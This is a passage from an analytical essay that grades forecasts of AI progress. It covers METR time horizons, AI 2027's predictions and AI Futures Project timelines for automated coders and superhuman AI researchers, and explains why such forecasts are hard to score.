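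She also doubts that the unit will keep its meaning at such lengths. Several people can hardly share an hour of debugging, but a month-long software project splits fairly naturally into parts. If most long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra expects splitting projects up to work only partly, because deciding how to divide one might itself take months.

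### AI 2027 and the 2025 survey

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on these measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

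At 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone forecast to take 12 months takes about 18. The scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place in 2027. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

The average hides errors in both directions:

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
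|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Forecasters in a separate 2025 survey made similar mistakes. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

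The first error is partly due to the benchmark, whose faulty problems limit an honest model to a score of about 84%. Both forecasts were above that limit, but they may still have been reasonable forecasts of coding ability.

The scenario's forecast for METR's 80% horizon is harder to grade because its published graph contained an error. Progress by February 2026 was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdko's LessWrong thread called this strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential growth.

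The best models fell well short of the forecast at the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite, about a ninth of the forecast of four hours. Mythos Preview reached four hours by May 2026, so the forecast was only about five months early. When growth is this fast, a ninefold error in the forecast horizon can correspond to an error of only a few months in the date.

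Naam grades the scenario much more harshly. He finds that its estimate of the length of real research tasks AI can do was more than a hundred times too high. He acknowledges that its authors had forecast horizons on METR's scale and had warned that real work might be very different. His result is a reason not to apply the forecast to real work, but it does not show that the forecast was wrong on METR's scale.

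### Jumps that forecasters expected and missed

Extending a straight line on a log scale cannot predict a change in the growth rate. Some forecasters tried to predict such changes, with mixed results.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought it plausible that AI models would reach eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at just over two hours. Extrapolating the trend would have given a closer forecast.

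Forecasts for 2026 erred in the other direction, underestimating how much AI would speed up AI progress. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. But in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice the old pace with AI's help and would have progressed at 1.2 times the old pace without it, which implies a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2).

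Even forecasters known for expecting rapid change thought this unlikely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. In February they had graded AI's contribution as behind *AI 2027*, but they now put it five months ahead.

A result that had only a one-in-25 chance under a model is good evidence that something in the model is wrong, provided the result is accurate. This result is less certain than a benchmark score because outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the old forecasts of AI's contribution may have been much more accurate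 than they now seem.

### Forecasts of general AI and its effects

You can forecast a benchmark score or a time horizon by extending its trend to a given date. To forecast when AI will replace researchers or automate office work, you also need to know the score or time horizon at which this would happen, and nobody knows that.

The AI Futures Project regularly makes such forecasts. One of its milestones is the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that forecasting this milestone from METR's chart has a huge weakness, because it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does.

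Suppose one forecaster thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of one working month and another thinks it needs one working year. These thresholds differ by a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings. Even if the forecasters agree on every measurement, their forecast dates will be 14 months apart if the horizon doubles every four months, and 25 months apart if it doubles every seven.

The project now prefers to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It estimates how quickly the gain above 1 doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the gain of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be 5 times as fast after 18 months and 9 times as fast after 24. Uplift is closer to the milestone than task length is, but it is harder to measure. If today's true figure were 1.25, engineers would reach both speeds six months later.

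These forecasts have changed a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a *superhuman AI researcher* would exist before 2029. A company would choose such an AI, working without any people, over the best human researchers working without AI. By 10 November, he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

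They used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extrapolated the recent rate of improvement in *research taste*, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. Another extrapolated the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. A third kept only the runs of the project's own model that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up, and it gave the earliest date. The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because several depend on the same company's data and METR's report influenced the final forecasts most.

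In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi expects fast progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many people are making large changes now because they failed to make smaller ones earlier.

It is too early to judge most forecasts of fully general AI, and none has yet proved right. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that a company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by only 25%. In November, OpenAI still described people as a core part of its research. If the year ends without full automation, that will be only weak evidence for her estimate, since someone who had said 1% or 30% would also have expected that outcome.

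Forecasts of job loss have the same problem, and they also depend on how employers adopt AI, which can't be predicted from a trend in test scores. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Even if that came true, how many people would lose their jobs, and when, would still depend on adoption.

Some warnings have shorter deadlines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. The magazine calls an overthrow by May an outlier view and reports that most people in the field think such extreme risks are a few years away. Christiano's forecast is also difficult to grade, since a "reasonable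 chance" has no number attached and would be compatible with nothing happening.

Short-range forecasts of practical effects have done much better. *AI 2027* was close on OpenAI's revenue and correctly predicted that AI personal assistants would struggle to find many users in 2025 while coding agents began to change programming. These forecasts looked less than a year ahead and concerned products that already existed or soon would, so they offer little evidence about the accuracy of superintelligence forecasts.

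### Why the record is hard to score

METR's chart dates from March 2025, so there have been less than two years to test any forecast based on it. At a doubling time of seven months, two years is only about three doublings.

The forecasts also share data. Schrittwieser and Cotra both extended METR's chart, and *AI 2027* used the same horizons in its model. One unexpectedly strong AI model can therefore make many forecasters look too cautious at once. Counting each forecast as a separate test would overstate the evidence about extrapolation.

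Later revisions to measurements can change whether a forecast appears to have missed. In August 2025 Greenblatt expected horizons to double every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, this rate gives 4.8 hours six months later, just below METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Starting from the higher figure for GPT-5 that METR (2026) later published, it gives 7.5 hours, well inside the interval.

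Smaller choices also affect horizon estimates. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It also estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November also replace the measure in use when people made their forecasts for 2026.

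Growth rates are easier to score than levels. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours spans a factor of 2.7, so the 2.3-fold timing error ErnestScribbler considered could put a true horizon of 24 hours at 10 or 55 hours, well outside her range, without changing the measured pace of progress.
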